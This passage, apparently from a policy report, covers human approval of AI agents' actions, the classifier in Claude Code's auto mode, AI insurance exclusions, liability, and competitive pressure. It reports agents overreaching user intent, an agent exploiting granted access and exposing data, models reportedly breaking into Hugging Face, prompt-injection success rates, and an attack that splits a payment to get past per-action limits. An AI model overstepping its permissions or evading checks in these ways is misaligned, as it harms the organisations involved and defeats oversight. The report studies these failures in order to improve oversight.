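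Many users then stop the prompts from appearing. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic counted 5% who allow any command and another 43% who allow anything that runs through a programming language such as Python, which is almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. Switching them all off is the most complete form of auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without permission prompts.

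*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on auto-approve, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't explain enough (a few reports involve both). The reports can't show how often auto-approve leads to damage, because people write them when something has gone wrong.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review can miss a command that deletes a database or reads a password, because the command may leave no trace in the finished code. In the AWS repair chain, for example, a developer who reads the pull request sees the edit but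 not everything the agent did to produce it.

In a study by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents reported approving actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents, but awareness evidently isn't enough to make people read approval prompts. The volunteers described their own habits, and the sample was not meant to be representative. The results are still useful because, unlike most data on this subject, they don't come from a company that sells agents.

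### From approving to interrupting

People give agents more freedom as they gain experience using them. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they used it over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by watching it and stepping in when necessary.

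That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stepping in also works only if somebody is watching and has time to stop the harm, and an agent can delete a database in a second.

Anthropic describes the rise in auto-approve as a steady accumulation of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. The comparison also involves different kinds of user, because it covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been keen on autonomy from the start. Claude Code also showed approval prompts by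 default, so new users saw them whether or not they wanted them.

Outside Claude Code, people are less involved in harder tasks than in simple ones. Of the tool calls made by agents that customers built on Claude, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions.

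Anthropic also cites data on its own staff to support its claim of a deployment overhang. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Some of the overhang is justified caution. The METR estimate that Anthropic uses for comparison, nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A company that won't let an agent run five-hour jobs on its live systems when half of them would fail isn't holding back autonomy that the agent could safely use. The rest of the overhang matters for the future, because autonomy could jump without any new model if companies removed the approval prompts.

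Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a financial interest in this view because it earns more when agents work without waiting, but the independent evidence on ignored prompts also supports it. Anthropic's data come from one vendor and mostly from software work, where people can test the results. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much skill as doing it.

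### A second model instead of a person

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated check, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project run immediately. A separate AI model, the classifier, checks nearly everything else before it runs. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions and decides whether to allow them.

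The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might influence its decision. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete a job with a similar name, the classifier should block the deletion because the job may belong to someone else. The agent then has to find another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

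To compare auto mode's check with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

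The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's. Adding an inattentive person to the automated check would therefore have raised the total caught by about half a percentage point.

The testers worked in a test environment and had no database of their own to lose. They knew the vendor was evaluating them but didn't know on what. Developers protecting their employer's systems might well do better than 13.6%. But the low stakes don't easily explain why testers caught fewer commands after many prompts, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

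The classifier also makes mistakes. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who read the prompt would judge this better than any classifier, because they would know what they had agreed to.

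Researchers outside Anthropic have found a similar weakness. AmPermBench is a set of 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files, each with a fixed list of things the agent may touch. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that automated permission systems missed some overreach on these tasks when the request was deliberately ambiguous. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) used the same tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, all of which now have automated checkers. It found that checkers do better when they are given an explicit account of what the user has authorised. Providing this account puts some of the work back on people, but only once per task.

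In a further test, commissioned by Anthropic, the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against Claude models with no permission checks, so the attacks failed mainly because of the models themselves. Checking made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% with Codex's automated review, which therefore stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded. OpenAI has since updated the review.

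### More autonomy, possibly less harm

Auto mode raises an agent's autonomy because people decide on fewer of its actions. It may still lower dangerous autonomy if the developer was approving every action without thinking.

Suppose a company's agents attempt ten dangerous commands a year. At the testers' rate, between eight and nine would get past a person, while about one would get past auto mode. With auto mode, the agents could do nearly eight times as much work before the same number of dangerous commands got through. But if the company's reviewers are careful and catch 95%, switching to auto mode would more than double the number that get through, from one every two years to slightly more than one a year.

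Anthropic also has evidence from real use, but it is harder to interpret. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so auto mode could still have the higher rate across all sessions. For example, if the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions out of equal totals, those would include 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions. People who choose auto mode may also do different work from those who keep manual approval.

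A stronger objection is that one flaw in the classifier could cause severe harm at many companies. Inattentive people make unrelated mistakes, but every company that uses auto mode relies on the same classifier, so an attacker who finds a command that it always allows can use that command against all of them. None of these tests measures the chance of such a failure. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

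Neither kind of check helps with actions that look harmless one at a time. In the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker who split a large payment into small ones succeeded every time, because company policy allowed small payments without approval. A limit on the total stopped the attack completely. The retailer's refund agent would also need a limit on the total, since a $50 limit on each refund would still allow 1,000 refunds of $49.

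### Whether companies can keep careful reviewers

The case for human approval therefore depends on people exercising judgment, but even experts can defer to an agent without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trial with 50 analysts experienced in estimating cause and effect. Each analyst used Claude Code to work out whether an advisory programme had helped a fictional cooperative's farms, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

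The analysts faced four choices of method, each with two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent made an honest case for it. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most later repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

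The trial doesn't show that experts would approve something dangerous, because neither option was wrong. The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been chance (p = 0.069). The researchers had told the agent to take a side, and the analysts were new to farming. Deferring to the agent may even have been sensible, since 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. But if a company counts an expert's signature as an independent check on the agent, the check may be much weaker than it looks. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a question about human oversight, and the finding is unfavorable to Anthropic's own product.

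People can review an agent's work carefully, but they get less done. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of it but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent did, and they finished less. A company that measures its staff by output will discourage this kind of review.

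Attention becomes scarcer as people run more agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's agents worked six hours in interactive sessions for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. At six to one, an employee who gives five minutes of attention to each hour of an agent's work spends half the day on supervision. If the ratio doubles, the employee must either supervise all day or give each hour half as much attention.

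*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Permission prompts probably caused little of this, because Anthropic already used auto mode by default for its own coding and agents also wait for instructions and answers. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost very little, but a manager who sees a queue of waiting agents will be tempted to cut the steps that need a person.

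Companies could instead make those steps easier. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agent design undermines oversight and that long use of automation erodes the skills oversight needs. They want developers to take supporting the people who supervise agents as seriously as improving the agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) suggests prompts that connect a request to the agent's earlier actions and show their combined effect, which could expose the split payment, for example.

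Asking for approval less often may also help, but *Approve What, Exactly?* concludes that it does so only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter. A company could let an automated check handle routine commands and save human approval for deleting data, moving money or changing access rights. A reviewer who sees three such requests a day has time to read them. The software can also make that approval mandatory, so a tired developer can't turn it off. This would put a real limit on autonomy, though only for the actions that require approval.

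### The wait at enterprise customers

Large companies are getting auto mode, which increases Claude Code's autonomy, later than other customers. It began on 24 March 2026 as a preview for teams, with enterprise customers to follow within days, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). All users could choose it by 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had set a different default.

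Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Anthropic said this would give their administrators time to review the change, and planned to make auto mode their default too "in the coming month". On 22 October, when it announced auto mode for most of its other Claude apps, it still said it would email enterprise administrators before switching their organisations.

By then the planned month was over. Enterprise customers had kept the old default for more than two months longer than individuals and teams. The announcement gave no date for switching enterprise customers.

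So far this looks like a pure delay, because it ends on Anthropic's schedule and auto mode doesn't first have to pass any test set by enterprise customers. But the delay may not have made those customers safer. A company whose developers approved everything spent more than two extra months with the weaker check. Some companies didn't wait. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks entirely, and that Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees.

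Enterprise administrators can still make manual approval the default or turn auto mode off. After the switch, companies will have to change a setting to keep the approval prompts they now get by default. Many companies told VentureBeat in August that they expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future. The share of them that change the setting would be better evidence of lasting caution than their answers, especially if Anthropic also published how many of the remaining prompts their developers refuse.

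## Insurance and liability

Even after a company's reviewers approve an agent, the company's insurer may demand controls before covering it, charge more for a riskier one, or refuse cover. But insurance can also increase autonomy, because a company that couldn't survive a large loss may let an agent act alone once an insurer has agreed to pay for the damage.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance weakens a company's reason to be careful (economists call this moral hazard), so it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses more than make up for that. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, but the paper describes many cases in which insurance failed to make anyone safer.

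### Controls, premiums and refusals

Requiring controls is the most direct method. An insurer might cover the retailer's refund agent only if the payment system limits each refund to $50. This changes the retailer's behaviour if the insurer knows which controls prevent losses and can check that they are in place. The retailer must also want the cover enough to comply, and rival insurers must not offer the same cover without the condition. If the insurer discovers a missing control only after a loss, it can refuse to pay, but the agent has already done the harm.

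A premium that rises with risk still lets the company decide whether to deploy an agent. Suppose an agent saves a company $2 million a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of a $20 million loss. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, which is also the fair premium. Insurers charge more than that to cover their costs and make a profit. According to Trout, they typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums. At 40% the premium would be $500,000, and the company would still be $1.5 million ahead, so it would deploy the agent. The premium would have to reach $2 million, ten times the expected loss, to cancel the saving.

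A premium that doesn't stop the agent may still make it safer. If a control that costs $50,000 a year halves the chance of the loss, the fair premium falls by $100,000, so the company saves money by adding the control. This works only if the insurer can see the control and charges less for it. Trout cites a somewhat similar case in car insurance, a US study in which drivers became 30% safer after letting their insurer monitor them in the hope of a discount. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing agents in much the same way, by estimating losses based on an agent's observed behaviour, its setting and what customers stand to lose.

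For insurance premiums to discourage risky permissions, the person who chooses the agent's permissions also has to bear the cost. If the retailer pays for insurance from a central budget, the manager who wants the refund agent has little reason to care how much it adds to the premium.

An insurer's refusal to provide cover restrains a company only if the company knows about the refusal and is unwilling to bear the loss itself. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. One reason is that business customers routinely turn away suppliers who lack the right cover. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed bodies to verify AI systems, sponsored the research, and CSIS recommends such bodies as a remedy.

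For agents, "prohibited" is probably too strong. A large company that can't insure the agent in the example still expects to gain $1.8 million a year and can absorb a $20 million loss, so it goes ahead. A company worth $15 million would risk bankruptcy and might well hold back. Companies that go ahead without insurance also have more reason to be careful, because they will pay for the whole loss.

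### The exclusions of 2026

Insurers wrote most business policies without AI in mind, so they have been covering AI-related losses that they never priced. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". General liability insurance is the basic cover against claims by outsiders. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording, offered insurers three optional AI exclusions for this cover. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of each exclusion.

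| Form | Cover it changes | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and invasion of privacy. ISO defines generative AI as a trained model that can create content or responses, including text and code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. An agent built on a language model fits that definition. The law firm Lathrop GPM warns that even incidental use of AI may trigger the exclusions.

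These exclusions probably affect agents less than their broad scope suggests. If a retailer's refund agent emails a customer a false accusation of fraud, the retailer could lose its cover for the defamation claim. But general liability insurance is not a company's main protection against a deleted database, because ISO removed digital losses from it during the 2000s and 2010s. A wrong refund is the retailer's own loss, so no third party has a claim for liability insurance to cover. Most of the harm that agents have done so far falls under other policies or is uninsured.

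The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy, which protect directors and officers, trustees of benefit plans, and companies whose clients sue over mistakes in their work. The exclusion removes cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. As CSIS points out, a company could lose its cover if a claimant merely alleges that AI was involved. According to Lathrop GPM, absolute exclusions of this kind can also remove cover for claims over a chatbot's statements and over inadequate AI controls. A company with excellent controls therefore loses the same cover as one with none, and improving its controls doesn't restore it.

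Cyber insurance matters more for agents. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing policy wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions. QBE, for example, pays for an ordinary cyber incident even if AI contributed to it.

Insurance cover is harder to determine when there is no attacker. In one example, a company gives an agent access to its network to repair security weaknesses, but the agent exploits one, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. Many policies pay only if there was unauthorised entry, and there may have been none because the company gave the agent access. Some insurers are also discussing targeted exclusions. One would cover a failure of a single model that hits many companies at once. Another would apply to costly decisions by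 an agent that was working as designed, by treating them as not being cyber events. If the second exclusion spreads, companies could lose cover for much of what they now let agents do alone. Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for agents, shortly before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

### How many policies have changed

More than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions with US state regulators, but nobody has published a count of the policies that contain one. An insurer may file a form just to have it ready. AIG, for example, has permission to use an exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it. In July, Joe Lam, a vice president at Verisk who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal he didn't yet know how many insurers were adopting them. In November, *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026)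 reported that some of the groups that had filed exclusions still weren't using them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes most insurers as silent on AI.

The filings indicate that insurers were protecting themselves against the largest losses first. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports an analysis by the data company Insuraviews of filings up to 21 April. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for policies that start paying once a company's basic cover has run out. Seven insurers made over 60% of the AI filings, so the trend may involve fewer insurers than the total suggests.

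Regulators have rarely refused these requests. CSIS cites a report by The Information that regulators approved more than 80% of them, while Insuraviews found that they had approved about 41% of filings and refused fewer than 1%. These figures are compatible if most of the other filings in Insuraviews's count were still pending, in which case regulators approved at least 97% of the filings they had decided.

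Many buyers don't seem to know whether their insurance covers AI risk. Lucas (2026), in *Your clients think cyber covers their AI risk*, tells insurance brokers that their clients are usually wrong to think cyber policies cover it. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, adds that most clients haven't checked whether their policies exclude it. Both articles address brokers, who earn commission when worried clients buy more cover, but their account is plausible. A company that learns about an exclusion only when its claim fails has borne the risk without reconsidering its use of the agent.

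The exclusions have not yet stopped autonomy from spreading. In Illumio's October survey, 70% of organisations had let AI take over decisions that a person used to approve, and the survey covers much of the period in which insurers were filing the exclusions. The main effect may come later, as companies renew their policies.

Insurers are also acting before they have many losses to learn from. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, quotes John Doyle, head of the broker Marsh, as seeing "very limited claim activity to date". Marsh earns money by placing cover and opposes broad exclusions, but Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports similar evidence from a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, in which companies that use AI barely appear. A company can therefore infer from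 an exclusion that its insurer is uncertain about AI, but very little about whether a particular agent is dangerous.

### Insurance written for AI

Companies that lose their ordinary cover can sometimes buy it back from a specialist insurer, whose terms can serve as conditions for giving agents autonomy. AIUC insures each customer for up to $50 million. It requires certification against AIUC-1, its own standard for agent safety and reliability, and outside assessors repeat their evaluation every quarter. If an agent gets worse after the first review, the assessors should catch it within months, sooner than many companies would through their own reviews.

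Munich Re has sold a different product, aiSure, since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the AI system does worse. Munich Re has to understand a system well enough to set that target, and it evaluated one mortgage-screening tool itself. Armilla AI, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million in coverage against poor performance, false outputs and breaches of regulations.

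Companies that only use another company's agent may face much lighter checks. An addition to AXA XL's cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not users of services such as ChatGPT. Testudo does sell to companies that build vendors' AI into their operations, and one of its selling points is that it doesn't require "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Big "I". Competition between insurers can undermine required controls, because a retailer that dislikes one insurer's conditions can go to another that requires less.

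The spread of specialist cover suggests that insurers' refusals to cover AI will be temporary. In cyber insurance, exclusions came first, and a separate market then developed over about 20 years. CSIS thinks AI could follow the same path and wants governments to speed up the process so that insurance accelerates AI adoption. China's government issued guidelines with a similar aim in March 2026. Insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about uninsurable AI are exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some claims and new cover will develop.

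If they are right, the exclusions will hold back some companies for a few years at most. The danger will then depend on what the new policies require. The Insuraviews analysts expect insurers to restore cover for AI use that a company has disclosed and an auditor can check. This would improve on a blanket exclusion, because a company could regain cover by making its agents easier to inspect.

### Many losses at once

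Insurers are least willing to cover the failure of a model that many companies share. Suppose one insurer covers the agent from the first example for 1,000 companies, at $500,000 each, and so collects $500 million a year. If the losses are independent, it should expect about ten a year, costing $200 million in total, and most years will be close to that. But if every agent runs on the same model, and the 1% is the chance that the model fails everywhere, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $20 billion in about one year in a hundred. The expected annual cost is the same, but a $20 billion loss would bankrupt an insurer that had only those premiums to draw on.

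Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Insurers can protect themselves by excluding such events or setting low limits, as cyber insurers commonly do, but then they have no financial reason to prevent the harm they don't cover. Specialist policies with limits of $25 million to $50 million are useful for a problem like a broken checkout but leave most of a disaster uncovered.

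Insurers also find it hard to tell safe users of AI from careless ones. A survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market found that insurers collect little data on customers' AI use and sometimes don't know whether a customer uses it at all. An insurer that can't tell safe users from careless ones has to charge both the same, which gives neither a reason to improve. The AI records that companies keep for their own reviews could help, if the companies were willing to share them.

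### Harm a company can't pay for

Liability law is supposed to make a company care about harm to outsiders by making it pay for it, but a company can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell and others have studied this as the judgment-proof problem.

A firm worth $50 million might run an agent with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $5 billion of harm, for example through a breach that spreads across many organisations. Society's expected loss would be $5 million a year. The firm can lose only its $50 million, so its own expected loss would be at most $50,000 a year, or 1% of society's. If the agent earned the firm $1 million a year, the firm would gain by running it, even though society's expected loss would be five times those earnings.

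The firm also has too little reason to make the agent safer. A control that costs $500,000 a year and halves the risk would save society $2.5 million a year, but would save the firm only $25,000. If the same agent could cause only $50 million of harm, the firm would face the whole expected loss. Liability therefore deters harm reasonably well up to the amount the firm can pay, but hardly at all beyond it, where the harm is worst. Large companies have the same problem, but only with much larger disasters.

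Voluntary insurance doesn't solve this. Full cover would cost at least $5 million a year, and nearly all of that would protect victims rather than the firm. The firm has no financial reason to insure more than the $50 million it could lose. An insurer that covers only that $50 million has little more reason than the firm to prevent the other $4.95 billion of harm.

Trout mentions one reason a poor firm might take more care. If an accident would cost the firm everything it has, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to the victims, so precautions cost the firm less than they seem to. Shavell notes that this effect is small when an accident is unlikely. In the example, it lowers the real cost of the $500,000 control by at most $500. According to Trout, studies of environmental accidents find strong evidence that firms with too few assets take too little care, and some evidence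 that compulsory insurance helps.

Victims may also fail to collect damages that a company could afford to pay. They have to discover the harm, trace it to an agent and persuade a court that the company was at fault. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke in. It asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for defensive work, and CSIS reports that OpenAI has not agreed.

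Contracts also move liability away from the companies that build the models. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees for the previous 12 months, and its competitors offer similar terms. Claims that a model infringed intellectual property are an exception. Under the cap, a retailer that pays $300,000 a year for an agent and suffers a $20 million loss could recover at most 1.5% of it from the developer. This gives the retailer a strong reason to be careful, but leaves the developer, who knows most about the model's faults, with less reason to prevent the loss.

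### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test of whether insurers can make companies safer. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, when ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, was a major problem. Insurers raised prices and began to require multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, in addition to a password. An insurer's refusal to renew probably did more to persuade companies that had put off this precaution than another warning from their own security teams.

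According to Trout, insurers' prices and the share of premiums they pay out in claims have since returned to their levels before the pandemic. That fits the idea that the new controls worked, but doesn't prove it. Insurers also limited what they would pay for the largest attacks, which reduces claims without preventing attacks. And Trout blames much of the original surge on the pandemic, when a sudden move to remote work left companies exposed, so claims might have fallen anyway.

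Cyber insurance largely failed to regulate security, according to a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that CSIS describes. Insurers competed on price and coverage, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They arguably also helped to finance the criminals by reimbursing ransoms. Trout, citing the same scholars, adds that insurers can hire lawyers who keep damaging findings about a breach hidden. This can reduce what a company owes while making it harder for anyone to learn from the attack.

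An insurer can profit from cyber cover without making any customer safer. It needs to predict total claims well enough to set its prices. In 2017, the industry paid out only 32.4% of its premiums despite two worldwide cyberattacks. Getting individual customers to improve their security is harder and less rewarding. If an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a competitor can win that customer with a lower premium the next year.

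An insurer can check fairly easily whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, which is a standard product, or a $50 limit in a payment system. An insurer might also require a person to approve an agent's important actions, but this is harder to check because a company could comply with a reviewer who approves everything. In Anthropic's test, paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. An insurer that wanted effective approval would have to test the reviewers, which a questionnaire can't do.

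### Compulsory cover and the nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance would address the judgment-proof problem directly, but only if the firm has to carry enough cover. The table shows the fair premium for the same $50 million firm at different levels of cover, before the insurer adds its own costs.

| Cover the firm must carry | Fair yearly premium | Saved on the premium by a control that halves the risk |
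|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| $100 million | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| $2 billion | $2 million | $1 million |
| $5 billion | $5 million | $2.5 million |

The firm still won't buy a $500,000 control if it must carry $100 million of cover, but it will at $2 billion, provided that the insurer notices the control and lowers the premium. It may instead give up the agent, since even with the control, premiums and precautions would cost more than the $1 million the agent earns. The premium then acts as a tax on risky use, much like the one Acemoglu and Lensman propose.

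Trout's two proposals for the companies that build the most advanced models differ in a similar way. A weak mandate would apply to many companies, require only about $100 million of cover and let insurers exclude catastrophes. Large developers could meet it through subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout expects it to achieve little. A strong mandate would apply only to a few frontier developers and only to specified catastrophes. It would require at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, and a subsidiary that insures only its parent wouldn't qualify.

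Insurers may not be willing to sell that much cover. They told Trout that they might cover a developer for a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, and Trout expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. A law requiring cover that nobody sells would amount to a ban, which Trout doesn't want. Trout would instead encourage developers to set up an insurer that they own together, and threaten to force existing insurers into a pool if the developers don't. Developers who shared the losses would have a reason to monitor each other's safety.

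Nuclear power is the model for this. When private insurers wouldn't cover reactors at a price operators could afford, the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made insurance compulsory and committed the government to covering the largest losses. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what it finds. The pool has almost everything that cyber insurers lacked. It also has no competitor for some of the compulsory cover, so an operator can't escape an inspection by changing insurers.

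Trout (2024) proposes similar rules for frontier AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Developers would be liable for catastrophes, and for events that could easily have become catastrophes, even if they had not been careless. The law would cap their liability and require them to carry insurance for it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory liability insurance, like that required for nuclear plants.

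The comparison with nuclear power has weaknesses. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, and a single federal agency monitors them. That agency's rules make it hard to say how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurers. AI models, by contrast, are built into many business processes, and a fault in one model could cause losses at thousands of companies. An insurer could inspect a few developers closely, but not every retailer that gives an agent access to its payment system.

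Government support could also make companies less careful. A report by AIUC and other companies, which CSIS describes, suggests that private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a catastrophic AI loss and an industry fund the next tens of billions, with the government paying only beyond that. Developers and insurers would then lose a great deal of their own money before taxpayers lost any. The same report warns that the US terrorism insurance scheme works in practice as a subsidy, and cites evidence that it has made those it protects less careful.

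These proposals would mostly restrain the companies that build models, not the companies that use them. Trout's 2024 proposal would make developers exclusively liable for catastrophes, so victims could claim only against them. This would make compensation simpler and give developers a strong reason to build safer models. But the company that gave the agent its permissions would not be liable for the worst accidents, so it would lose one reason to be cautious. Developers would then have to give that company another reason, for example by refusing to sell agents to customers who switch off the safeguards.

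## Competitive pressure and forecasts of how fast caution will give way

Insurance and liability make a risky agent more expensive to use, but holding an agent back costs money too, because rivals may win customers. How long a company stays cautious depends partly on what it gains by waiting and how much of that gain its rivals can take.

### What waiting is worth

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compare a firm that can invest now or later to the holder of a financial option. Investing uses up the option, so an investment that is profitable on average may still be a mistake if waiting is worth more. Waiting is worth most when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse and the firm will know more later.

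Suppose a retailer could let an agent run its payments without review. There is an 80% chance that the agent works well and gains the retailer 100 (in thousands of dollars, say), and a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault that costs 300. Adopting now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

If the retailer waits a year, it learns whether the agent has the fault and adopts only if it doesn't. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting is worth

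0.8 × 100 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 73

So the retailer should wait, even though adopting now would be profitable on average. The delay costs it about 7 but avoids an expected loss of 60.

Adopting now becomes the better choice if the retailer can catch the fault early and undo most of the damage. If the bad case costs only 30, adopting now is worth 74, slightly more than waiting. Waiting also helps only if the retailer learns something during the year. If nobody tests or uses the agent in the meantime, the retailer faces the same gamble a year later.

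### What rivals take away

Now suppose that rivals already use such agents and would take three quarters of the gain while the retailer waits. Waiting is then worth only

0.8 × 25 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 18

which is less than 20, so the retailer adopts now. The agent is just as likely to have the fault as before. Weaker competition wouldn't have been enough, though. If rivals took half the gain, waiting would still be worth 36. In this example they have to take more than 72.5% of it before the retailer gives in.

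The fault may also hurt outsiders, such as customers whose card details leak. If their losses come to 200, adopting now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × (300 + 200) = −20

to society. The retailer ignores the extra 200 unless the law makes it pay. If it had to pay, adopting now would be worth −20 to the retailer as well, and it would wait even if its rivals took the whole gain.

The rivals face the same choice. Suppose there are two identical retailers. If only one adopts, it immediately gains the 75 that the other loses. The table shows what each choice is worth to the first retailer.

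| | Rival waits | Rival adopts now |
|---|---|---|
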